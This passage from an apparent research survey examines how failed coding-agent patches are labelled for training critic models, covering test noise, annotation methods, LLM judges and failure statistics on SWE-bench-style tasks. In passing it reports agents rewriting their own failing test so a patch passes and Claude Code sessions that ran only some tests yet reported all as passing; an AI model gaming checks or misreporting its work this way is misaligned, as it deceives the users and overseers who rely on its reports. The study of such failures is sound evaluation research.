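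False passes are more valuable than ordinary failures for training a critic. Where a project has good tests, a developer can run them to find the flaws they catch. A critic is useful for finding the flaws they miss, and false passes are examples of those. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes one in a patch for Django, a web framework. The patch corrects the output of a function called `escape()` but omits a necessary change to code that processes web addresses. The developers' tests for this issue never run that code. To catch the flaw, a critic would have to notice that other code depends on the old output of `escape()`.

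When differential testing finds a false pass, it also provides a demonstration of the error, which a written critique can build on. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their 484 confirmed cases to test systems that look for errors that tests miss. False passes also come to light when maintainers reject some patches that passed the tests, or when defects appear after a merge. If nobody looks for false passes, they stay in the training data as examples of good work, and the critic learns to approve the flaws it is most needed to catch.

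### Why better agents leave noisier failures

An invented example shows how the agent's quality affects the labels. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, and the tests catch every flawed one but also wrongly reject 5 percent of the sound ones.

| Sound patches | Flawed patches | Sound patches rejected | All failures | False share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 300 | 35 | 335 | 10% |
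| 900 | 100 | 45 | 145 | 31% |

The tests are equally accurate in both rows. The better agent simply writes fewer flawed patches, so the wrongly rejected ones make up more of what fails. In general, let s be the share of patches that are sound, a the share of sound patches that the tests reject, and c the share of flawed patches that they catch. Then

false share of failures = a·s / (a·s + c·(1 − s)).

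If the tests caught only 90 percent of the flawed patches, the two results would rise slightly, to 11 and 33 percent.

The chance that a sound patch is rejected varies by task, so assuming a uniform 5 percent is unrealistic. A narrow test may reject nearly all sound patches on one task, while the tests on another reject none. Aggarwal and Hu found that as agents improve, they solve the tasks with fair tests and keep failing the ones with unfair tests. The best submissions in their study resolved about three quarters of the tasks on average, and their upper bound of 35 percent false failures is already higher than the figure in the second row of the table.

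Choosing which agents' failures to train a critic on therefore involves a trade-off. Weak agents' recorded failures are mostly real mistakes, but they are often easy to spot. Strong agents' mistakes are more like those a critic will face in future, but a larger share of their recorded failures are sound patches. These mislabelled patches would do the most harm to a critic that has to describe the flaw in each failed patch, because they train it to invent one.

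### What it costs to clean the labels

Rerunning the tests takes fewer resources than any other remedy. It uses computing time, but it finds flaky tests, which pass and fail at random, and some harness faults. It doesn't help with a narrow test, which rejects the same sound patch every time. Running all of a project's tests once also takes relatively few resources and catches some false passes, although Wang and colleagues had to exclude tests that only enforce coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces.

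Adding tests exposes more false passes but can create false failures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an automated way to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Its developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch. They corrected or removed those tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the remaining tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The developers examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. *SWE-ABS* reports the 53 tasks as a false-rejection rate of 10.6 percent, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this is the share of tasks with bad tests, not the share of sound patches that the tests reject.

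Language models are still poor at writing tests that accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated generated tests on 619 tasks with 82,579 patches by coding agents. The best system's tests reproduced the reported problem on 59.29 percent of the tasks, failing on the original code and passing with the reference patch. They also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9.21 percent of the tasks.

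Builders can handle false failures by changing the task or dropping it. Zhang and colleagues tried adding the missing requirement to the issue, but only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed their checks. Even a successful repair would not make old attempts usable, because the agent never saw the new requirement. If builders loosen the tests instead, they can regrade old patches. Aggarwal and Hu obtained usable tests this way for 93 of 108 flagged tasks, and most edits changed only about a dozen lines. But a looser test can also pass a wrong patch, as with one of their Pylint tests, which would accept a wrong file path.

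Dropping suspicious tasks is simpler. In a trial on tasks with known answers, Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 89 percent of the tasks with overly strict tests and only 4 percent of the sound ones. The trial used clear cases, so the judges would probably do worse on borderline ones. A builder who dropped every flagged task in SWE-bench Verified would lose 23 percent of the tasks but nearly two thirds of the best agents' failures, including many in which the patch was actually wrong.

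Human checks take the most work. To create SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, for a total of 5,097 reviews. The audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 more, and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro took 1,430. The experts who reviewed SWE-bench Verified still missed many overly specific tests, even though OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* named them as a problem to remove. These reviews also cover only tasks, which number in the hundreds or thousands, while a collection may contain 100,000 failed patches. For a critic, it probably makes more sense to check every patch in a small test set by hand and accept some noise in the training data.

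Cleaner labels may improve training, although the evidence comes from agents, not critics. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model separately on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Replacing the tasks the model never solved with ones it sometimes solved brought no such gain on average, probably because a fifth of the attempt groups the model could learn from still came from tasks with faulty tests.

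## How is a cause assigned to a failed patch?

Researchers find out what is wrong with a failed patch by writing rules that sort patches automatically, reading the patches themselves, or asking a language model to read them. Rules take almost no effort to run, while a person may need more than half an hour for one trajectory. What counts as a cause also differs between the methods.

### One issue and four failing patches

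In this invented example, a to-do program stores tasks with due dates. The function `parse_date` in `dates.py` turns typed text into a date, `add.py` saves new tasks, and `display.py` prints the list and marks overdue tasks. A user reports that a task added in December with the due date "5 March" appears as nine months overdue, and that "5 Mar" has the same problem. The user meant next March, but the program fills in the current year whenever the year is missing.

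The developers changed `parse_date` so that a date without a year moves to the next year if the day has already passed. Their two fail-to-pass tests call `parse_date` directly, one with "5 March" and one with "5 Mar". One of the pass-to-pass tests checks that a date typed with a year, such as "5 March 2024", stays as it is. Four patches by agents fail:

- Patch A edits the wrong file. It changes `display.py` so that tasks more than six months late no longer appear as overdue, and the stored date stays wrong.
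- Patch B is a partial fix. It moves "5 March" to next year but misses the branch of `parse_date` that handles short month names.
- Patch C breaks unrelated behaviour. It moves every past date forward, including "5 March 2024".
- Patch D misreads the issue. Its agent thinks the user wants protection against past dates, so `parse_date` now stops with an error if a date without a year has passed.

### Rules over test results and edits

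The simplest rules use only the test report. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, describe a Fujitsu repair agent that makes eight attempts at each task and submits one of the patches. It left 126 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified unresolved, and the researchers sorted these by their test reports. They counted 115 (91.3 percent) as wrong fixes, where the patch applies but doesn't make the fail-to-pass tests pass. Another 6 (4.8 percent) were regressions, where the patch breaks at least one pass-to-pass test, and the last 5 had no stored trajectory or report.

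Under this rule, patches A, B and D are wrong fixes and only C is a regression. The label "wrong fix" adds very little to the verdict, because someone training a critic already knew that the reported bug was still there, judging by the tests.

The two definitions also overlap, because a patch can leave the bug in place and break something else. Bahrami and colleagues call their categories mutually exclusive but don't explain where such a patch goes. It probably counts as a wrong fix. Many of the failing patches in Aggarwal and Hu's data had broken a working test, so 4.8 percent would be surprisingly low if it included every patch that broke one. The figure more likely covers only patches like C, which fix the issue but break something else, so it is a poor measure of how often the agent damages working code.

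SWE-bench's six outcomes distinguish the example patches better. B is partially resolved, because one of its two fail-to-pass tests passes, and C is "breaking resolved". A and D are no-ops. But no patch can count as partially resolved on a task with only one fail-to-pass test, like the median SWE-bench task. If the developers had tested only "5 Mar", B would be a no-op too.

Other rules compare the patch with the reference patch. Sun and Hansen (2026), in *BC-Bench*, built 101 bug-fixing tasks from Microsoft's business software Dynamics 365 Business Central, whose code is in a specialised language called AL. They ran GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each task. Of the 505 attempts, 176 failed, spread over 50 tasks. A rule then asked the following questions in order and stopped at the first yes:

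| Question | Label | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Did time run out before the agent submitted a patch? | Timeout | 4 (2.3%) |
| Does the patched code fail to build? | Build failure | 10 (5.7%) |
| Does the patch edit none of the files in the reference patch? | Incorrect file | 52 (29.5%) |
| Does it edit one of those files, but none of the regions that the reference patch changes? | Incorrect region | 32 (18.2%) |
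| Does it overlap one of those regions? | Wrong solution | 78 (44.3%) |

This rule identifies patch A as an incorrect file, which the test report could not show, but it labels B, C and D all as wrong solutions. Combining it with the six test outcomes gives each of the four patches a different pair of labels, so the rules seem to work quite well together.

Patch E leaves `parse_date` alone and changes `add.py` to move the date forward just before it saves a new task. If users enter due dates only through the `add` command, E does what the issue asks for. It fails because the tests call `parse_date` directly. It also edits a file that the reference patch doesn't touch.

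| Patch | What is wrong | Wrong fix or regression | Six test outcomes | Comparison with reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong file | Wrong fix | No-op | Incorrect file |
| B | Partial fix | Wrong fix | Partially resolved | Wrong solution |
| C | Broken unrelated behaviour | Regression | Breaking resolved | Wrong solution |
| D | Misread issue | Wrong fix | No-op | Wrong solution |
| E | Nothing | Wrong fix | No-op | Incorrect file |

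E gets the same labels as A under every rule. A critic trained on these labels would learn that repairing the date in `add.py` is as bad as hiding the overdue mark.

Agents sometimes produce working fixes in unexpected files. In Nebius's 2024 collection, the agent opened none of the files that needed changing in 17 percent of its successful attempts. Some of those patches may have passed only because the tests were weak, and an agent can edit a file without opening it in the viewer, so the true share of such fixes is probably smaller. Reference patches in BC-Bench are small, with a median of nine lines in one file, so an alternative fix has little to overlap with. But Sun and Hansen removed tasks whose tests depended directly on how the developers had written the fix, which should have excluded many cases like E.

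Sun and Hansen call the overlap a proxy for whether the agent found the right place to edit. Applying it to the 329 attempts that passed would be an easy test of the proxy. If many of those also edit none of the files in the reference patch, "incorrect file" is weak evidence of a mistake. Sun and Hansen report no such comparison, so the 29.5 percent is best read as the share of failures in which the agent edited none of the files the developers edited.

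Rules of this kind can also produce categories that describe the test harness and give a critic no information about the code. When Bahrami and colleagues ran their agent on 128 Java tasks, their failure categories included missing test results (25 percent) and anomalous test patterns (6 percent).

### Reading the patches

Sun and Hansen then read the failures in their largest group, 78 wrong solutions from 22 tasks. For each task, they looked at the issue, the reference patch, the agent's patches and the output of the failing tests. They labelled 10 tasks as incomplete fixes, which leave out a special case or a necessary follow-up change. Another 10 had incorrect business logic, such as a wrong condition or calculation, and in the other 2 the agent misused the AL language or its libraries. These labels describe the flaw in the code more specifically than "wrong solution" does. B would be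 an incomplete fix, but C and D would probably both be incorrect business logic.

They gave one label to each task, reasoning that repeated attempts often produced related or identical patches. Some did, but their appendix lists 54 distinct patches among the 78 failures. On four of the tasks, all five attempts failed with different patches, and each task still received a single label. If B, C and D had come from repeated attempts at one task, this procedure would have given all three the same cause. A critic needs a label for each patch because it will have to comment on individual patches.

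The reading also covered only the wrong solutions, so nobody checked the 52 attempts labelled "incorrect file", where a sound patch like E would be. Sun and Hansen don't report how often two readers would choose the same label.

Researchers normally assign causes using a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions and examples. To create one, they usually start by reading a sample of failures without any categories and noting what went wrong in each. They then group the notes, name the groups and define what belongs in each. Two or more people separately label the same new sample, compare their answers, rewrite the definitions that led to disagreements and try again on fresh cases. Once they agree well enough, they can divide the remaining failures between them.

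Most of the work of assigning causes goes into borderline cases. Patch A edits the wrong file, perhaps because its agent understood the request but searched badly, or perhaps because it thought the user was complaining about the display. If it misunderstood the request, both "misread issue" and "wrong file" fit. A codebook needs a rule for choosing between them, such as checking how the agent restated the problem before it edited anything. Someone who has only the patch cannot apply that rule.

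Raw agreement between readers can look better than it is, because people who use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two readers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two readers sort 100 patches into "wrong solution" and "other", each chooses "wrong solution" 80 times, and they agree on 80 patches. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A common convention calls values above roughly 0.6 substantial. By this measure, the two models that looked for points of divergence in Li and colleagues' study reached only about 0.13.

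The most carefully documented human labels for agent trajectories come from the AI evaluation company Patronus AI. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with a background in software engineering and debugging marked the errors in 148 trajectories. About 30 were attempts at SWE-bench tasks, and the rest came from GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web and using tools. The error categories fall into three areas: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The annotators found 841 errors and recorded the step, category, evidence, description and impact (low, medium or high) of each.

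Machine-learning researchers then reviewed 63 of the trajectories and changed 5.6 percent of the annotated steps in the SWE-bench part and 5.3 percent in the GAIA part. Deshpande and colleagues take these low rates as a sign of high agreement. Agreement between two people labelling separately would be stronger evidence, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label has little reason to replace it. The reviewers' corrections most often involved invented facts and wasteful repetition of tool calls, so those categories may be harder to apply than the overall rates suggest.

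These labels have two drawbacks for training a critic. They list every error in a trajectory, nearly six on average, but don't mark which one made the attempt fail. On the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also limited the length of the agent's output and forced it to explore, partly to bring out errors. The agent still made the mistakes itself, but under conditions a developer would be unlikely to choose.

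Careful reading is also slow. Annotating a SWE-bench trajectory took close to 40 minutes, or about two hours with all checks included. At two hours each, the 102,990 failures in CoderForge-Preview would take roughly 206,000 hours.

### Asking a model to find the error

Deshpande and colleagues made their collection mainly to test whether language models could take over this work. Each model received a full trajectory and the list of categories, and had to report each error and the step where it occurred. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the category and the step right for 18 percent of the errors in the GAIA trajectories and 5 percent in the SWE-bench ones. For SWE-bench, its accuracy on the step alone was 24 percent. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench trajectories because they averaged over 600,000 tokens.

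Those models date from spring 2025, and newer ones would very likely do better. The scores were also rough, because there were only about 30 coding trajectories. So 5 percent is a poor estimate of what a judge can do today. The difference between the two parts is still informative, because accuracy fell as trajectories got longer, and attempts at repository tasks are long.

A judge also needs suitable categories, and a fixed list may not fit the agent. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, let language models write the codebook from the agent's own trajectories:

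1. A model reads a sample and describes the type of task, the roles or phases in the agent's work, and recurring signs of trouble such as loops and tool errors.
2. It proposes named failure types in three groups, covering the system around the agent, particular roles or phases, and knowledge of the subject.
3. It merges duplicates and drops types without evidence in the trajectories. Over 203 runs of the procedure, the median list shrank from 24 types to 20.
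4. Four models label five new trajectories separately and then discuss their answers. The list is ready when their average kappa on broad areas reaches 0.75 and it covers enough of the errors they found. Otherwise the procedure edits the list and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The last step copies how people test a codebook, but Cemri and colleagues point out that it shows only that the models apply the list consistently, not that their labels are correct. To check correctness, they compared the labels of a four-model panel with the human experts' labels in TRAIL, using only the 117 GAIA trajectories and leaving out the coding ones. The panel's kappa with the experts was 0.725 on the three broad areas and about 0.34 on the 20 detailed categories.

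The detailed figure is the relevant one for a critic, because the label "reasoning error" would describe all four patches in the example without helping anyone repair them. The models also agreed with each other much more than with the experts. After discussion, kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.59 to 0.79 on the detailed categories, while each model's kappa with the experts was between 0.30 and 0.33. High agreement among the models is poor evidence that their labels are right, since discussion brings answers closer together and models trained on similar text may share the same misreadings.

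Even the result for broad areas depends on how the votes are counted. In a simpler version without discussion, kappa was 0.68 when a label needed only one model's vote to count, and 0.31 when it needed votes from three of the four models.

Cemri and colleagues also argue that the lists are useful, and they support this claim with evidence from repository tasks. SWE-agent, running GPT-5, resolved 25 of 50 SWE-bench tasks without pausing to check its work. When it paused to do so three times per attempt, it resolved 30 with free-form reflection, 34 with a fixed list of 14 failure types and 35 with the list made from its own trajectories. Having a list seems to help, but the agent resolved only one more task with the tailored list than with the fixed one.

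The labels' usefulness does not show that they name real causes, either. In another experiment, a judge used failure types to choose among five attempts at each command-line task in Terminal-Bench. A list of failure types made from mathematics competition problems worked at least as well as the list made for Terminal-Bench for all three agents tested. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came from the selection software around the list and simple features of the trajectories.

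Tailored lists are also hard to combine. The lists made for six kinds of task shared only 14 percent of their failure types on average, and even within SWE-bench the researchers made separate lists for SWE-agent and Claude Code. Someone pooling failures from several agents would first have to translate each list into common categories, which would bring back some of the problems of a fixed list.

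### Flaws in the patch and faults in the process

Suppose the agent behind patch C ran only the two tests it had written and then reported that all tests passed. Skipping the project's other tests was a fault in the process. The flaw in the patch is that it changes dates typed with a year. A full test run would have exposed that flaw, but skipping it would not have made a correct patch wrong.

Labels for behaviour describe the process and may not identify why a patch failed. Cemri and colleagues ran Claude Code on 50 SWE-bench tasks in three versions, which gave 150 sessions, and GPT-5 labelled each session from the record of actions and the patch. In 61 sessions, the label was that the agent ran only some of the tests but reported success for all of them. Of these, 25 (41 percent) were unresolved, compared with 26 of the other 89 (29 percent) and 34 percent of all sessions.

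If partial testing were causing the failures, the gap should be much larger than 12 points. With so few sessions, a gap of this size could easily be chance. More than half of the sessions with the label ended in a resolved task, and about half of the failures happened without it. A critic that treated the label as the cause of failure would be wrong about most of the patches it flagged. It could still fairly criticize the agent's report as misleading, which a user may well want to know.

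Another label, for patches that changed unrelated files or restructured code without need, looks more like a cause. It applied to 12 sessions, 11 of which were unresolved. The label describes the patch itself, which may be why it predicts failure so well, although 12 sessions are very few. The extra edits may have broken something, or the agent may have edited widely because it was struggling with a hard task. Bahrami and colleagues found a similar pattern with patch size. Their agent resolved 82 percent of tasks when it changed one to four lines and 42 percent when it changed more than 100. After they controlled for other systems' results on the same tasks and the length of the attempt, the difference was no longer significant, so large patches may mostly be a sign of difficult tasks.

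Passing attempts contain process faults too. On 17 Terminal-Bench tasks with mixed outcomes, Cemri and colleagues found a median of four failure types in failing attempts and three in passing ones. They also asked models to predict whether attempts at mathematics problems had succeeded. When the models had to go through the list of failure types before answering, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures) fell by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real faults in attempts that ended with the right answer and predicted that those attempts had failed. A critic trained to report every fault in a trajectory could easily learn to do the same.

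Some process faults occur outside the attempt that produced the submitted patch. On 34 of the 126 tasks that Kozuchi Agent failed, at least one of its eight attempts had produced a passing patch, but the selection step chose a failing one. For someone improving the system, selection is the cause of those 34 failures, but each submitted patch still needs its own label.

When a critic reads whole trajectories, the timing of an error matters as well as its type, so it helps to separate three moments. The decisive error is the step that sets the attempt on course to fail. The first visible sign is the earliest output that would show an attentive reader that something is wrong. The point of no return is the step after which the agent can no longer recover, because it has submitted its patch or has too few steps left. For example, the agent behind patch A might make the decisive error in its third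 step, when it searches for the word "overdue", finds `display.py` and decides that the fault is there. If it prints the stored date at step 25, the wrong year is the first visible sign, and the agent could still change course. If it never looks at the stored date, the hidden tests provide the first sign, after the point of no return.

The large study of command-line agents mentioned earlier traced how failures begin, develop and sometimes end in recovery. The researchers annotated 1,794 complete trajectories by hand, covering more than 63,000 steps. Most failures began within the first few steps, and many stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. The main source was what the researchers call epistemic errors, which are roughly mistakes about what the agent knows or assumes.

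These were Terminal-Bench tasks, in which an agent might configure a server or process data, and the timing may differ when the agent has to find its way through a large project. But if the pattern holds for repository tasks, trajectories used to train a critic that monitors an agent as it works should be labeled at the early wrong assumption. A critic trained on labels placed at a later failing test or error message would learn to flag problems when it is often too late. The early assumption is harder to find, however, and annotators are more likely to disagree about it.

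Since repository tasks come with tests, someone can further check a proposed cause by repairing only the alleged flaw, leaving the rest of the patch alone and running the tests again. If patch B passes once it handles short month names, the missing case was the cause, and the repair is exactly what a critic should ask for. The same check works for C after adding a condition that leaves typed years alone. It is of little use for A and D, where the repair would replace the whole patch. It could be misleading for E, because moving the patch's change into `parse_date` would make the tests pass and seem to confirm that the agent had edited the wrong file. Because the check depends on the quality of the tests, it makes sense to look for narrow tests before assigning any causes.

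## Which mistakes are most common?

Researchers who read failed patches mostly find code in roughly the right place that does the wrong thing or only part of what the issue needs. Rates for each mistake vary widely between studies. A wrong location accounts for about 5 percent of failures in one study and nearly half in another. Some of that gap reflects real differences between agents, but much of it comes from how the researchers defined and counted mistakes.

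### What people found

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers three tools that all ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet: the agents OpenHands and Anthropic's Tools + Claude, and Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers drew 150 issues at random from the 329 in SWE-bench Verified that at least one tool had failed to solve. Two people wrote a codebook from 50 OpenHands attempts, then four people labelled the sample, two working independently on each case. The work took about 720 hours. Agreement between labellers (kappa) ranged from 0.72 to 0.77, both for the type of failure and for the step where the decisive error appeared.

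One study sorted 342 failures into 25 subcategories, grouped by whether the agent went wrong in locating the fault, repairing it or checking the repair. The subcategories are far more specific than a label like "wrong fix". One Django task was to make a password-reset link stop working once the user changes their email address. The patch read a field called `email`, but Django lets projects give that field another name, so the fix worked only where the field kept its usual name. In another task, the patch wrapped the failing code in a handler that ignored every error, which stopped the crash but left its cause in place. In a third, the agent's patch failed the agent's own test, and the agent rewrote the test.

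An error in locating the fault occurred in 51.3 percent of Agentless's failed issues. About half of the two agents' failed issues included an error in checking and revising the patch, a phase Agentless lacks. For OpenHands, that share rose from 27 percent on easy tasks to 64 percent on hard ones. Liu and colleagues also attribute roughly 65 percent of cases to flawed reasoning, 25 percent to missing knowledge and 10 percent to trouble with the environment. These estimates of cause are less certain than the category labels because the agreement scores don't cover them.

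Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lingxi*, read far fewer failures, but from a stronger agent. Lingxi gives a model lessons drawn from a project's earlier issues, and with Claude 4 Sonnet it resolved 74.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Of 20 randomly chosen failures, six (30 percent) were incomplete fixes, five changed the wrong file or function, five had faulty logic, two were overfitted, and two fixed the issue but broke something else. With only 20 cases, the true share of incomplete fixes could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent.

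One of the six incomplete fixes was for the Astropy task described at the start. The issue was mainly about making the line pattern ignore case, but the patch compiled the pattern without the flag that does this, so "incomplete" understates the failure. The "overfitted" label is harder to defend, because the researchers define overfitted patches as tailored to specific tests, but their example is a patch that tried to handle every possible case. They settled doubtful cases by discussion and report no agreement score for these labels.

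### What a model found

Deng and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify nearly 4,000 failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro. They wrote the categories by hand after looking at a sample of runs. GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and chose one category. Each run could take at most 50 turns and cost at most $2. The percentages below are shares of the failures that ended with a submitted patch.

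| Model | Failures with a submitted patch | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Incorrect file | Instruction following | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 511 of 689 | 50.3% | 31.3% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 147 of 541 | 39.5% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 4.8% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 235 of 533 | 25.5% | 7.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 377 of 712 | 35.0% | 56.5% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
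| GPT-4o | 569 of 789 | 45.2% | 36.7% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 304 of 643 | 25.0% | 48.7% | 19.7% | 1.6% | 4.3% |

Missed edge cases, a separate category, never exceed 0.8 percent. Runs that produced no patch failed for other reasons. GPT-5 had 394 such runs, and the judge attributed 380 of them to misuse of tools. Sonnet 4 mostly ran out of context or got stuck in a loop.

These numbers are best treated as rough. The count for GPT-4o exceeds the 731 tasks in the public set, and the shares in the paper's text differ from those in its table by a few points, so they may come from different versions of the data. To justify using a judge, Deng and colleagues cite the SWE-agent study, where automated labels matched human ones 87 percent of the time, but that check predates GPT-5. A judge that sees only the last 20 turns can also miss an early wrong assumption, which is where most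 failures began in the study of command-line agents. The reported rate of syntax errors, nearly a third of Opus 4.1's failed patches, seems high. Running the patched files through a parser would settle this without a judge.

### How failed trajectories differ from successful ones

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares successful and failed runs by OpenHands, SWE-agent and a third agent, Prometheus, on SWE-bench Verified and on Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. It relies mostly on counts rather than on reading the runs. Failed runs were longer for every agent. On Verified, OpenHands averaged 99 steps in failed runs and 54 in successful ones, while SWE-agent averaged 180 and 152.

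A critic that reads trajectories could easily learn to treat length as a sign of failure, but failed runs tend to be shorter than successful ones on the same task. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 of their agents. When they compared different agents on the same task, however, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, which probably explains much of the first result. The second may reflect stronger agents doing more work on each task. Critic developers need a comparison that holds both the agent and the task fixed, and neither of these does. Collections with several attempts by one agent at each task would allow it.

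Majgaonkar and colleagues also checked which files and functions the patches changed. Failed patches changed every file in the reference patch in 73 to 81 percent of cases on Lite and 59 to 67 percent on Verified, while passing patches did so in 92 to 97 percent. Missing a reference file is therefore a warning sign, at least in Python, and this supports the file-based rule that Sun and Hansen used. However, only 28 to 32 percent of passing patches on Verified changed every function that the developers changed, so a critic that objected whenever a patch missed one would reject most working patches.

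### The results side by side

The table groups the results by the four causes described earlier, plus a fifth for patches that edit the right place but use the wrong logic. Entries without a percentage give the closest category in that study.

| Failures | Wrong place | Partial fix | Broke something else | Misread issue | Right place, wrong logic | Outside these causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
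| Deng and colleagues: 511 patches by Opus 4.1 | 4.9% | 0.8% edge cases | No category | 2.7% | 50.3%, including partial fixes | Syntax errors 31.3%, other 10.0% |
| Liu and colleagues: 150 issues | 51.3% of Agentless's failed issues | Incomplete repair | No category | Misleading issue, issue interference | Defects in strategy or implementation | Faulty checking, in about half of the agents' failed issues |
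| Yang and colleagues: 20 patches by Lingxi | 25% | 30% | 10% | No category | 25% | Overfitting 10% |
| Majgaonkar and colleagues: 550 patches on Verified | 37% missed a reference file | Not sorted | Not sorted | Not sorted | Not sorted | Not sorted |
| Sun and Hansen: 176 attempts with Opus 4.6 | 47.7% | 20.5% | No category | No category | 23.9% | Timeouts and build failures 8.0% |
| Bahrami and colleagues: 126 tasks | In "wrong fix" | In "wrong fix" | 4.8% | In "wrong fix" | 91.3% "wrong fix" | Missing records 4.0% |

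Several categories don't fit the columns well. Overfitted patches often work only on the reported example, so they could count as partial fixes, which would raise Lingxi's share from 30 to 40 percent. Deng and colleagues define a wrong solution as incorrect, incomplete or missing the core problem, so their 50.3 percent probably includes most of their partial fixes and some misread issues. A patch that solves the wrong problem usually looks like a wrong solution to anyone who doesn't check how the agent understood the request, so the low figures for misreading are weak evidence that agents seldom misread.

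Definitions most clearly affect the figures for patches that break existing behaviour. Lingxi's 10 percent covers only patches that fixed the issue but broke something else, and the 4.8 percent from Bahrami and colleagues probably does too. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a framework for numerical computing, instead counts every failed attempt that breaks an existing test, whether or not the requested feature works. By that count, regressions appear in 44.1 percent of failures by Codex 5.3 and 65.4 percent of those by Gemini 3.1. The projects and agents also differ, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. A critic should check every patch for regressions, including patches that don't fix the issue.

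Studies also differ in how many labels they allow per attempt. Liu and colleagues permit several, while the judge in *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of longer upgrade tasks, must choose the most fundamental one. The percentages also depend on which failures are counted. Wrong solutions make up 39.5 percent of GPT-5's submitted failures on SWE-Bench Pro but about 11 percent of all its failures, because most of its failed runs ended without a patch.

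In Sun and Hansen's row, nearly half of Opus 4.6's failures were in the wrong place, which is surprising for a strong model. Part of the reason is again the definition, which includes patches that edit the right file in the wrong region. But the wrong-file share alone is 29.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the older Opus 4.1 on SWE-Bench Pro. Programming language may explain this high share, since Sun and Hansen's tasks are in AL, which models have probably seen much less of than Python.

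### Right file, wrong level

These labels don't fully explain some failures. The task matplotlib-23476 concerns a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, such as those of newer Macs, Matplotlib doubles a figure's dots per inch so that it looks sharp, and keeps the original value in the attribute `_original_dpi`. When a program saves the figure with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects, the method that prepares the figure for saving, `__getstate__`, stores the doubled value. Matplotlib doubles that value again when the program loads the figure, so repeated saving and loading raises the resolution from 200 to 400 to 800.

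The developers fixed this by changing three lines. `__getstate__` now restores the original resolution just before saving. The people who checked the task for SWE-bench Verified estimated that it would take less than 15 minutes, but none of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared solved it.

The best agent worked on it for 61 steps. It found the right file, `figure.py`, and understood that the resolution was doubling. It then tried to stop the doubling by editing four other files, all in the code that draws figures on screens. This was the wrong part of the program to change, because the doubling is deliberate and the bug is that the program stores the doubled value.

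This was one of 12 tasks that no agent solved even though the reference patch changed at most ten lines in one file. For each task, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' work with the reference patch. The best agent found the right file on all 12 tasks and edited it on ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to fixes at the wrong level or with the wrong scope. An agent might change the code that calls a faulty function instead of the function itself, or add new behaviour where the developers removed some. In the other two failures, one agent abandoned a correct fix partway through and the other used the wrong commands for typesetting formulas.

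Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a similar mistake on a Django task. Reading back a field with a fixed list of choices could return a value of an unexpected type. Prometheus solved the task by changing how a choice is converted to text. SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug, but SWE-agent then tried to change how Python builds the class of choices, and OpenHands added new code at the database-field level. A critic that checked only whether the agent had reproduced the bug would have found no fault with either attempt.

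Some of these ten failures may not be errors of judgement. They come from tasks that no agent solved, where narrow and wide tests are most common. The 12 tasks also averaged more fail-to-pass tests than 25 equally small tasks that every agent solved (2.42 compared with 1.24), although this difference disappeared among the very smallest patches. A fix at another level can be sound, as with patch E in the to-do example. For matplotlib-23476, someone could save and load a figure several times with the agent's patch applied and see whether the resolution still grows. Testing the behaviour the user complained about would make each of the ten labels much more convincing.

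### Do stronger agents make different mistakes?

In the SWE-Bench Pro results, the judge chose "incorrect file" for 2 to 9 percent of the submitted failures by Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11 percent for GPT-4o and 20 percent for Qwen3 32B. This suggests that stronger agents rarely edit the wrong file. If so, older collections will overrepresent easy errors and underrepresent errors of judgement.

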